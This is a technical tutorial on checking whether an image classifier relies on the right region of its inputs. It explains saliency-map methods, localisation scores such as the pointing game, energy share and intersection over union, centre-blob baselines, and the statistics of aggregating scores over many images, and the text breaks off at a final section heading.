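# Using saliency maps over many images to check whether an image classifier relies on the right region

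## What the check does and the argument behind it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled and then measure its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which parts of a picture the network used. To find out, researchers compute a saliency map, an array that scores each pixel or patch of an image by its importance to one output of the classifier. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps or heatmaps.

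Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use the example of polar bears to explain why saliency maps are needed. If "polar bear" is the only class in a dataset whose photographs contain snow, a network can label every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow, and its accuracy will be the same as if it had detected the bear. One way to check for this is to find photographs of snow without bears and of bears without snow, and test the network on them. Another is to compute a saliency map for an ordinary photograph of a bear on snow, which is appealing largely because it requires no new photographs.

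In this example, snow is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately created a shortcut by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the label, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures of the same kind can show which of these rules a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that seemed to detect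 pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals see more cases than others. It did much worse on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

A single saliency map can't show whether a network relies on the polar bear across images. The network might rely on the bear in a close-up and on the snow when the bear is small and distant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trust in one prediction from trust in a model, and point out that a feature can matter a great deal in one image and little overall, or the reverse. They therefore showed people explanations of several representative predictions. The check described here automates that idea. Researchers compute maps for hundreds or thousands of images, use a program to compare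 each map with a region that people have marked, and judge the network by the results.

### From class scores to saliency maps

For an image $x$, the network computes one number for each class $c$, the class score or logit $S_c(x)$. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A last operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

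A saliency map can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the choice matters a little. The probability of "polar bear" rises when the logit for "polar bear" rises, but also when the logit for "camel" falls. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit rather than the probability to generate artificial images typical of a class.

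There is no single correct way to turn a logit into a saliency map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), notes that "importance" has no rigorous definition, and that a map has as many unknown importance scores as the input has features, with only one prediction to determine them. Each method therefore uses its own definition of importance. Knowing four methods is enough to follow most of the literature.

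The input gradient is the simplest. If the logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$ of the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$:

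$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A high value means a very small change to the pixel would move the logit a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and there the function may have gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and brightens it by degrees into the photograph, adding up the derivatives along the way. For input value $i$ and network output $F$,

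$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that is pure black in the photograph always gets a score of zero when the baseline is black, so the bear's nose may be missing from the map however much the network depends on it.

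Grad-CAM works further inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide learned filters across the image; each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer and weight each feature map by the average derivative of the logit over its $Z$ cells. Then they add the weighted maps together and set negative values to zero:

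$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the areas that count as evidence for the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels across.

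Occlusion uses no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the importance of the patch is the drop in the output,

$$M_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

with $P_c$ in place of $S_c$ if one follows Zeiler and Fergus exactly. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's best guess became "tennis ball". The price is one run of the network for every position of the square. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network finds the object or uses the surrounding context, so the question behind the check is about as old as the maps.

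These methods can disagree about the same network and the same photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the patches identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The older methods they tried had lower correlations with occlusion.

### The check, step by step

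In *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, Szandała and Maciejewski (2021) carried out a version of the check simple enough to serve as a template. They retrained ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on nine classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

1. Choose the images. Most people take them from the dataset at hand, sorted by class. Szandała and Maciejewski had about 500 photographs per class.
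2. Choose the class to explain. It can be the true label or the label that the network gave, and the two part ways when the network is wrong. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the highest-scoring class, while Dabkowski and Gal supplied the true label. If a network calls a polar bear a camel, the map for "camel" concerns the mistake, and the map for "polar bear" concerns whatever support the right answer had.
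3. Compute a map for each image, with the same method throughout. Szandała and Maciejewski used Grad-CAM.
4. Compare each map with the marked region, the box or pixel mask in which people have said that the proper evidence lies. The result is a localisation score, of which there are several kinds. Szandała and Maciejewski used the energy share, the fraction of the map's total positive importance that falls inside the region. They let Detectron2, an object-detection program, draw the boxes in place of human annotators. Where it drew more than one, they kept the highest share, and they left out images in which it found nothing.
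5. Combine the scores. Szandała and Maciejewski averaged them by class and got 85% for dogs, 74% for camels and 28% for snowboards.
6. Conclude. On their reading, the higher the number, the surer one can be that the network has learned the object and not the background. They passed eight of the nine classes. When they inspected the snowboard maps by eye, they found the importance in the sky.

The network's accuracy on snowboards was 82%, in line with most of the other classes, so accuracy alone would not have suggested a problem. The network labelled only 23% of the camels correctly, the worst result of the nine classes, yet three quarters of the importance fell inside the boxes. The energy share therefore does not measure how accurate the network is.

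### What "attends to" means

People who run the check tend to report that the network "attends to" or "looks at" the object, but the important claim is that the network relies on it. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature in the image changes its output. The polar bear classifier relies on snow if replacing the snow with sand, without changing the bear, changes the score for "polar bear". Reliance comes in degrees, and the classifier may rely on both the snow and the bear.

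Whether a classifier relies on a region doesn't depend on whether people look there. The term "saliency map" can be confusing because in vision science it means a map that predicts where people will look. For a network that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. If the maps are right, that figure measures how far the network and the people used the same places. A network could use different places from people and still rely on good evidence.

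Attention weights don't measure reliance either, although they can be mistaken for a saliency map. A transformer, the type of network behind many recent classifiers, cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, computes attention weights that set how much each patch draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that attention weights give an incomplete picture in an earlier kind of network, the LSTM with attention, because an input can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In transformers, too, an input can influence the output by routes other than attention.

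### Two checks with one name

The procedure above, which uses saliency maps to test a network, is often called a sanity check, but in research papers that term now mostly means a test of the saliency method itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and looked at whether the map changed. A method that produces much the same map for the scrambled network cannot help debug the real one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test to networks that draw boxes around objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new transformer design.

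If the saliency map for a polar bear is bright on the snow, either the network relies on the snow or the method has put the importance in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the difficulty of telling these apart as their reason for deriving a method from axioms instead of testing it on images. Localisation scores can likewise be used to grade either the maps or the network. Selvaraju and colleagues used agreement with human-drawn boxes to rank map-making methods. On the same network, boxes derived from Grad-CAM missed the object in 56.5% of images and boxes derived from the input gradient in 61.1%, and they counted the difference in favour of Grad-CAM. Szandała and Maciejewski instead trusted the maps and used a similar score to grade the network.

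### The argument and its premises

When the saliency maps over many images put most of their importance inside the marked regions, people who run the check conclude that the network relies on the right evidence. That conclusion also depends on five further premises, which they seldom state.

1. *The map is faithful.* Its high scores fall on what the network relied on for that image. Suppose that a method favours sharp outlines whatever the network does. It will then mark the bear even if the network used only the snow.

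2. *The score tells a map drawn to the object from one that would land there anyway.* Photographers put their subject in the middle and make it large, so a blob at the centre of the frame, placed there without consulting the network, will often overlap with the bear. The score has to separate a map that follows the network's evidence from a map that profits from the photographer's habits.

3. *The marked region holds all the proper evidence and nothing else.* This can fail in two directions. A rectangle around a bear takes in the snow between its legs, and importance that falls there counts as importance on the bear. In the other direction, some proper evidence may lie outside. Szandała and Maciejewski describe a photograph of a valley with a person in the foreground: the detector boxed the person, while the network, correctly, used the landscape.

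4. *The images examined include the cases where the network would go wrong.* Take again the network that relies on the bear in close-ups and on the snow at a distance. A sample of close-ups will give it a high average, and the average will be correct for those images.

5. *Evidence from the right region is evidence of the right kind.* A map gives a place, and several features can share a place. The bear's outline encloses its shape, but also its white colour and the texture of its fur. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant; a map for that answer could lie entirely on the animal. Szandała and Maciejewski concede the point for their own method, which would not catch a network that recognises taxis by their yellow paint.

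## Scoring one map against a marked region

Researchers use several localisation scores, and the same map can do well on one and badly on another. Some scores can also be high for a map that doesn't depend on the network, because of where photographers put their subjects.

In the formulas below, $M_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. The marked region $R$ contains $|R|$ pixels, and the image contains $N$ pixels.

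### Five localisation scores

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, give the network the name of an object in the photograph, compute the map for that class and record a hit if

$$\arg\max_p M_p \in R$$

and a miss otherwise. If the photograph contains three chairs, a peak on any of them is a hit. The accuracy for a class is hits divided by hits plus misses, and they average it over the classes. Nothing but the peak counts. A map with its brightest pixel on the bear's ear and nearly all its remaining importance on the snow is a hit. So is a map for an image that the network misclassified, because the experimenters supply the class.

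The energy share takes in the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed it as an extension of the pointing game:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}$$

The fraction of a map's total importance that falls inside the region goes down when the map scatters weak importance over the background, which the pointing game would miss. This score ignores how the importance is spread inside the region, so a map whose only nonzero pixel is inside the region scores 1. The score also depends on the region's size. A uniform map scores $|R|/N$, the region's share of the image.

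Intersection over union measures whether the map covers the object. One chooses a threshold $\tau$, keeps the set $B_\tau$ of pixels whose importance is at least $\tau$, and divides the area that this set shares with the region by the area that the two cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|B_\tau \cap R|}{|B_\tau \cup R|}$$

Only a map that fills the region and stops at its edge can score 1. Once a pixel passes the threshold, its exact importance does not affect the score. When the marked region is a box, researchers usually draw the tightest box around the pixels they kept and compare the two boxes, often counting an overlap of 0.5 or more as a success.

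One can avoid choosing a threshold by always keeping as many pixels as the region has. With $k = |R|$, the top-$k$ share is

$$T = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(M) \cap R|}{k}$$

This score uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it doesn't change if the most important pixel becomes a hundred times more important. Because both sets contain $k$ pixels, the intersection over union at that cut is always $T/(2-T)$, so reporting it alongside $T$ adds no information.

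Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, wanted to know how much classifiers depend on context, and for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes around the objects, they computed the ratio of mean importance outside the box to mean importance inside it:

$$Q = \frac{\frac{1}{N-|R|}\sum_{p \notin R} M_p}{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} M_p}$$

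Here a low number means that the map favours the object. A uniform map scores 1 whatever the size of the region, which is the main advantage of the ratio over the energy share. If $a = |R|/N$ is the region's share of the image, each can be worked out from the other:

$$Q = \frac{a}{1-a} \cdot \frac{1-E}{E}$$

Like the energy share, the ratio does not depend on where inside the region the importance lies.

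### A worked example

Take a map of 4 by 4 cells in which the marked region is the central square of four cells, in bold:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & \mathbf{5} & \mathbf{2} & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{2} & \mathbf{1} & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest value, 6, is in a corner outside the region, so the map scores a miss in the pointing game. The values add up to 10 both inside and outside the region, so the energy share is 0.50. The four highest cells are 6, 5, 2 and 2, and three of them are in the region, so the top-four share is 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the same four cells pass. Their intersection with the region is three cells and their union with it is five, so the intersection over union is 0.60. Mean importance is 10/12 outside the region and 10/4 inside, a ratio of 0.33.

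| Score | This map | Uniform map | Blob on the four central cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit one time in four, with ties broken at random | hit |
| Energy share | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Top-four share | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Outside-to-inside ratio | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |

An energy share of 0.50 is twice what a uniform map would get. The map does clearly better than a uniform one on four of the five scores, and it fails the pointing game because of a single cell. More troublingly, the blob in the last column, which was placed at the centre of the frame without using any network, gets a perfect result on all five scores because the region happens to be there.

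### Thresholds

The example's score of 0.60 depends on the threshold. A common convention is to keep every pixel whose value is at least 20% of the map's highest. Here the cutoff is 1.2, which again selects four cells and gives 0.60. At 15%, the cutoff falls to 0.9, nine cells pass, and the score drops to 4/9, or 0.44. At 50%, only the cells with values 6 and 5 remain, and the score is 0.20.

The 20% and 15% conventions both come from research on weakly supervised object localisation, which tries to locate objects using a network trained only on image labels. Researchers in that field score saliency maps in the same way as people who run the check. Choe, Oh and colleagues reviewed several years of this work in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. Papers had reported steady gains over class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. On one set of bird photographs,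 reported success in both naming and locating the bird had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. But the papers had chosen their thresholds in different ways, and some newer methods produced flatter, more spread-out maps that scored higher at a fixed threshold without being better maps. When Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold and the same data for tuning, no later method beat CAM on average across their three datasets.

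They recommend scores that don't depend on one preset threshold. For boxes, they try every threshold, keep the one that gives the most successes over the whole set of images, and average the results for required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For masks, which mark the object pixel by pixel, they compute two quantities at each threshold. Precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map kept. Pixel average precision adds up the precision over the thresholds $\tau_l$, from the highest to the lowest, each time weighted by the gain in recall:

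$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

The 4 by 4 map scores 0.61 on this measure and a uniform map 0.25.

A map can lose points even when it correctly reports how strongly each patch of an image indicates the class, because the score measures coverage of the object rather than importance. A better threshold can't fix this mismatch. Choe and colleagues imagine a photograph of a duck cut into six patches and give the probability that a picture contains a duck given each patch: 0.8 for the head, 0.7 for each of two body patches, 0.4 for water, 0.3 for the feet and 0.1 for dirt. If a map reports exactly these numbers, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so the map can't match the outline of the duck. Its best possible intersection over union is 0.80, with the water included. Choe and colleagues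 prove that, for such maps, some threshold separates object from background perfectly only if every part of the object is at least as good a sign of the class as every part of the background.

Zhang and colleagues also found that maps that are good at pointing to an object can be poor at covering it. Their method, Excitation Backprop, passes a class's score back through the network along positive connections only. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", because the plain elephant map also highlighted a nearby zebra. The contrastive maps were the best at pointing in every test they ran. But when used to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, they failed on 57.0% of the images, compared with 38.7% for the plain version and 41.6% for the input gradient. The contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an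 object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

The score should not require the map to cover the whole marked region. A network that recognises polar bears by their heads relies on the bear, but a faithful saliency map would leave out the legs. Intersection over union would give that map a lower score for leaving them out, while the pointing game and the energy share would not.

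### What a point at the centre scores

Zhang and colleagues included a control in their pointing game that always points at the centre of the image. They used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and 40,137 photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object and often several kinds in one scene. The figures below are percentages of hits for maps of GoogleNet, a convolutional network. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

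| | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Input gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The input gradient scores 79.3% on VOC07, less than ten points above the 69.5% that someone could get without looking at the network or the photographs. The score is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses the objects than it seems on its own.

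The difficult subset makes guessing harder. For each class, Zhang and colleagues kept only images where objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the picture in total and at least one object of another class is present. On VOC07, the centre's score then drops by 27 points and the input gradient's by 18, which widens the gap between them from 9.8 points to 18.8. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a method that marks any conspicuous thing will find the bear when it is the only object in the photograph, but may mark the wrong object when there is another.

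One way to compare scores across image sets is to compute $(s-b)/(1-b)$, the fraction of the gap between the baseline $b$ and a perfect score that the score $s$ covers. For the input gradient, this is 32% on all the VOC07 images and 33% on the difficult ones. On COCO it is 21% for both. By this measure, guessing did worse on the difficult images but the maps did not. The formula is a little harsh because it gives no credit for a hit near the centre, even when the network did rely on an object there.

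With layer-wise relevance propagation, maps from an older network, CNN-S, hit the object in 68.1% of the VOC07 images, slightly less than the centre baseline. On COCO, the same method scored 32.5% with the same type of network, against 27.7% for the centre. The maps probably carried information about where the objects were, but the VOC07 photographs were too easy for the score to reflect it. A score at the level of the baseline therefore doesn't show whether a map is informative.

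All of these figures include a margin. Zhang and colleagues extended every marked region by 15 pixels so that coarse maps would not narrowly miss it. CAM's maps for GoogleNet are only 7 cells across in the shorter direction, so each cell covers 32 pixels when the map is stretched to 224. The midpoint of a cell that touches the object can therefore lie up to 16 pixels outside it. The margin is reasonable, but it enlarges small regions proportionally more. A box 100 pixels square becomes 130 pixels square, with 1.7 times the area, while a box 30 pixels square quadruples in area. The margin also makes the region easier to hit by chance, so a score that includes it can't be compared with a baseline that doesn't.

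Choe and colleagues tried the same idea with a blob instead of a point. Their map is highest at the middle of the image and fades evenly in all directions. On their threshold-free measures, the blob scored 48.9 out of 100 on ImageNet, 55.9 on the bird photographs and 46.7 on a third dataset, OpenImages. CAM averaged 62.4, 70.8 and 60.5 over three types of network. On OpenImages they also tested methods that people use to explain networks. The input gradient averaged 54.8 and integrated gradients 57.5, so the blob's score was about four fifths of each. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over many noisy copies of the image, scored about 45, below the blob, both with the plain gradient and with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network.

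The bird photographs also show how a network can use the bird and still produce a map that scores lower than the blob. When Choe and colleagues trained networks with randomly chosen settings, the resulting maps scored 45.0 on the box measure and the blob scored 54.4. They attribute the blob's score to the birds being mostly in the middle of the frame. Because every photograph in the set shows a bird and the task is to tell 200 species apart, they conjecture that the networks use only parts of the bird. If they are right, the maps scored lower because the box measure requires the whole bird.

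### The size of the object

A map can score well on a large object even if the object isn't centred. If a bear fills 80% of the picture, a uniform map has an energy share of 0.80. Because objects fill most of the frame in many ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM only on images in which the object took up no more than half the frame and the class had a single box. They drew 500 of these at random. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by how much it raises the class score. It had an energy share of 63.7%, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM, 41.3% for the input gradient, and 36.3% for RISE, which occludes the image with random masks.

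The exclusion limits the size of the boxes but doesn't determine their average size, and Wang and colleagues don't report a score for a uniform map. RISE did no better than a uniform map if the boxes filled 36% of the frame on average, but it put twice as much importance on the objects as chance would if they filled 18%. The ranking of the methods is valid in either case because they were all scored on the same images, but judging the network requires the uniform map's score.

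Comparisons between classes also need to account for box area. Szandała and Maciejewski reported that 85% of the importance fell inside the box for dogs and 28% for snowboards. Suppose, for illustration, that the dogs' boxes filled 60% of their photographs and the snowboards' boxes 10%. The ratio of importance per pixel outside the box to inside would then be 0.26 for dogs and 0.29 for snowboards, so the maps would be about equally concentrated on the two objects. Szandała and Maciejewski also inspected the snowboard maps and found the importance in the sky, which is better evidence of a problem than the 28%.

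Leaving out images with large objects means the result no longer covers close-ups, where the network may use different evidence. It is safer to keep those images and report them separately, with their own baseline.

### Boxes and masks

Boxes are quick to draw, and many datasets mark objects only with boxes. But a box always contains some background, and how much depends on the object's shape. An ellipse fills 79% of the tightest upright box around it. A ski 10 pixels wide that runs from corner to corner of a box 100 pixels square fills only about 14%, and any importance on the snow in the other 86% counts as importance on the ski. A check meant to detect whether a network relies on snow could therefore miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that masks would have made their test more accurate.

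With masks, the problem is that coarse maps extend past the edges. A Grad-CAM cell 16 pixels wide can't follow the outline of a leg, so some importance will land on the snow beside it even if the network used only the leg. A small tolerance helps, but it has the drawback already described.

Masks also take much more work to make, but programs can now draw them. Choe and colleagues used an existing segmentation network to draw masks for 1,000 extra bird photographs. On photographs that already had masks, the network's output scored 89.0 out of 100 in pixel average precision. That is good enough for most purposes, although errors in the mask may then account for a few points of any map's shortfall.

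Using a mask instead of a box changes the baseline as well as the score. A mask is never larger than the box around the same object, so a uniform map always scores the same or lower on the mask. A point at the centre of the frame can also fall inside the box but miss the object, as it would with a centred ring. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC07, where the centre point scored 69.5%, and masks for COCO, where it scored 27.7%. The drop has at least two causes, COCO's more crowded scenes and the tighter regions, and their figures don't separate the two.

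### Choosing the baseline

Researchers have used different control maps, and some are much easier to beat than others. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) used the pointing game to compare its maps with a map of random points. This baseline accounts for the object's size, since random points hit large objects more often, but not for its position.

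A recent test on video classifiers shows how much the choice of control can matter. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored maps on 300 clips of people handling things, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. A random map's highest point fell inside a box in 44% of the frames, and a centred map's in 70%. Integrated gradients also scored 70%, and Layer-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, scored 66%. Both methods seem to find the objects when compared with the random map, but not when compared with the centred one. MambaLRP and READ itself, which were designed for this type of network, beat both controls with scores of 90% and 81%.

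The random map had an energy share of 0.49, so the boxes must have filled about half the frame. This makes Layer-CAM's 0.68 and READ's 0.86 less impressive than they look alone. Trędowicz and colleagues also measured how much the top quarter of each map overlapped with the boxes. The centred map scored 0.32, close to READ's 0.33 and MambaLRP's 0.35. They attribute the centred map's success to objects being near the middle of the frame, and advise reading localisation scores together with tests of whether the maps are faithful.

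They give no energy share for the centred map, and calculating one would require choosing the map's width. Width makes no difference to the pointing game or to the threshold-free measures of Choe and colleagues, because a centred blob of any width ranks the pixels in the same order. But it does affect the average energy share, which approaches the centre's score in the pointing game as the blob shrinks towards a point, and the share of a uniform map as the blob widens. Anyone who uses the energy share should try a few widths and keep the one that scores best.

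An edge drawing of the photograph is a harder control than a centred blob, because it may mark a bear in a corner just as well as one in the middle. Tests that alter the network itself, described later, examine how far saliency maps differ from such drawings.

A localisation score should therefore be interpreted only against a baseline from the same images. The control map must be scored on the same marked regions, with the same margin and the same method of choosing the threshold. If several controls are available, the one with the best score is the baseline. For example, if 70% of a network's maps peak on the object and 70% of the objects cover the centre of the frame, a map that always peaks at the centre would also score 70%, so the network's score is no evidence that its maps depend on where the objects are.

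## Summing up the scores of many images

Once each map has a score, researchers usually report the average over all the images. An average depends less on luck than a single map does, because one photograph that happens to suit the network has little effect on the average of a thousand. It also makes cherry-picking harder. An author who prints three convincing maps may have left out thirty unconvincing ones, but an average over a whole test set includes them all.

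More images can't remove an error that the saliency method makes on every image. If $E_i$ is the energy share of image $i$, one can write

$$E_i = T_i + b + e_i$$

where $T_i$ is the energy share that a faithful map would have, $b$ is the error common to all images, and $e_i$ is an error that varies from image to image and averages out to zero. The mean over $n$ images is then

$$\bar E = \bar T + b + \bar e$$

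As $n$ grows, $\bar T$ approaches its value for all images of this kind and $\bar e$ shrinks towards zero, but $b$ does not change. Suppose a method shifts importance towards the middle of the frame, which adds 0.15 to every score, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, the typical distance between the sample's mean and the mean over all such images, is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. It falls from 0.05 for 25 images to 0.005 for 2,500, but the method still adds 0.15 to the mean.

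### What the mean hides

Take 1,000 images, of which 900 have an energy share of 0.80 and 100 have an energy share of 0.05. The mean is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.80 + 100 \times 0.05}{1000} = 0.725$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.711 to 0.739. No image in the set scores anywhere near that interval. A second network whose maps all score about 0.725 would get the same mean, although the two networks call for different responses. If the maps are faithful, the first network relies mostly on the background in a tenth of the images, and it may fail on those when the background changes. The median is even less help, because it is 0.80 for the first network and looks better than the second network's 0.725.

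A histogram of the scores would show the two groups. If there is room for only one more number, a low percentile is a good choice. The fifth percentile is 0.05 for the first network and about 0.725 for the second.

Results by class help if the failing images are concentrated in particular classes, as the snowboards were in Szandała and Maciejewski's check. But if the 100 failing images are spread evenly over ten classes, every class averages 0.725 and the breakdown doesn't reveal the failures. Other groupings, such as hospital, camera or object size, may then help if they were recorded.

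Looking at the lowest-scoring images requires no such records. In the example, the lowest 50 all come from the failing group, and a person looking through them may notice what they have in common. Sorting by each image's score minus its own baseline works better than sorting by raw score, which fills the bottom of the list with images of small objects.

Correct and wrong predictions also need separate averages. The network's accuracy reflects the problem with the 100 failing images only if the network mislabels them. A correct label with the importance outside the object is what one would expect from a shortcut, and averaging over all predictions makes this pattern harder to detect.

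### Explaining the predicted class or the true class

The choice between the true and predicted class matters only when the network misclassifies an image. In that case, the map for the true class can still highlight the object.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues give an example in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names it. Their method, D-RISE, hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records how closely the detector still reproduces a given box and name. They can choose any box and name, so they can also compute a map for an object the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector didn't report a backpack, but the map for "backpack" highlighted its straps. That map would get a high localisation score even though the detector had failed. In another photograph, the detector called a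 television a microwave. The researchers subtracted the map for one name from the map for the other, and they attribute the confusion to the television's surroundings.

Choosing between the true class and the predicted class can change the overall mean noticeably. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the energy share on those images averages 0.80. On the other 200, it averages 0.70 in maps for the true class and 0.30 in maps for the predicted class. The overall mean is then 0.78 with the true class and 0.70 with the predicted class. The predicted class is the better default because the check is about what the network bases its decisions on.

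Even so, a high score for a wrong prediction isn't reassuring. If a network classifies a polar bear as a camel and the map for "camel" lies on the bear, the network used the right region but classified it wrongly. If the map lies on sand behind the bear, the background probably caused the error. These errors have different remedies, which is another reason to report wrong predictions separately.

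### How many images are enough

Suppose that someone plays the pointing game with 60 random images and finds no misses. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve the same problem for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing no case among $n$ independent ones is $(1-\pi)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

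$$(1-\pi_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 images, this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answer, 5%, and is easier to remember.

The usual formula for a standard error is unreliable here. For scores of 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, where $\bar s$ is the share of hits. With 60 hits out of 60, this gives a standard error of zero, even though the network could still miss on other images. Miller intends the formula for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this kind for fewer than a few hundred data points. Both papers are about tests of language models, but the same statistics apply here.

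One can also turn the calculation round and work out how many images it takes to come across a rare shortcut.

| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance that 60 random images contain none | Images for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

A shortcut present in 1% of the images is therefore more likely than not to be missing from a sample of 60. Even 299 images may be too few, because a single odd map is easy to dismiss. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples, you need a little over 900 images. These figures assume that the map marks the shortcut whenever it is present. If the map marks it only half the time, you need 598 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

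A program can score a whole dataset, so these limits matter most when a person has to look at the maps or when a class is small. If 1,000 images cover 100 classes evenly, each class has ten images, and a class with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Even scoring the whole dataset doesn't test the classifier on kinds of images that the dataset lacks.

### Images that are not independent

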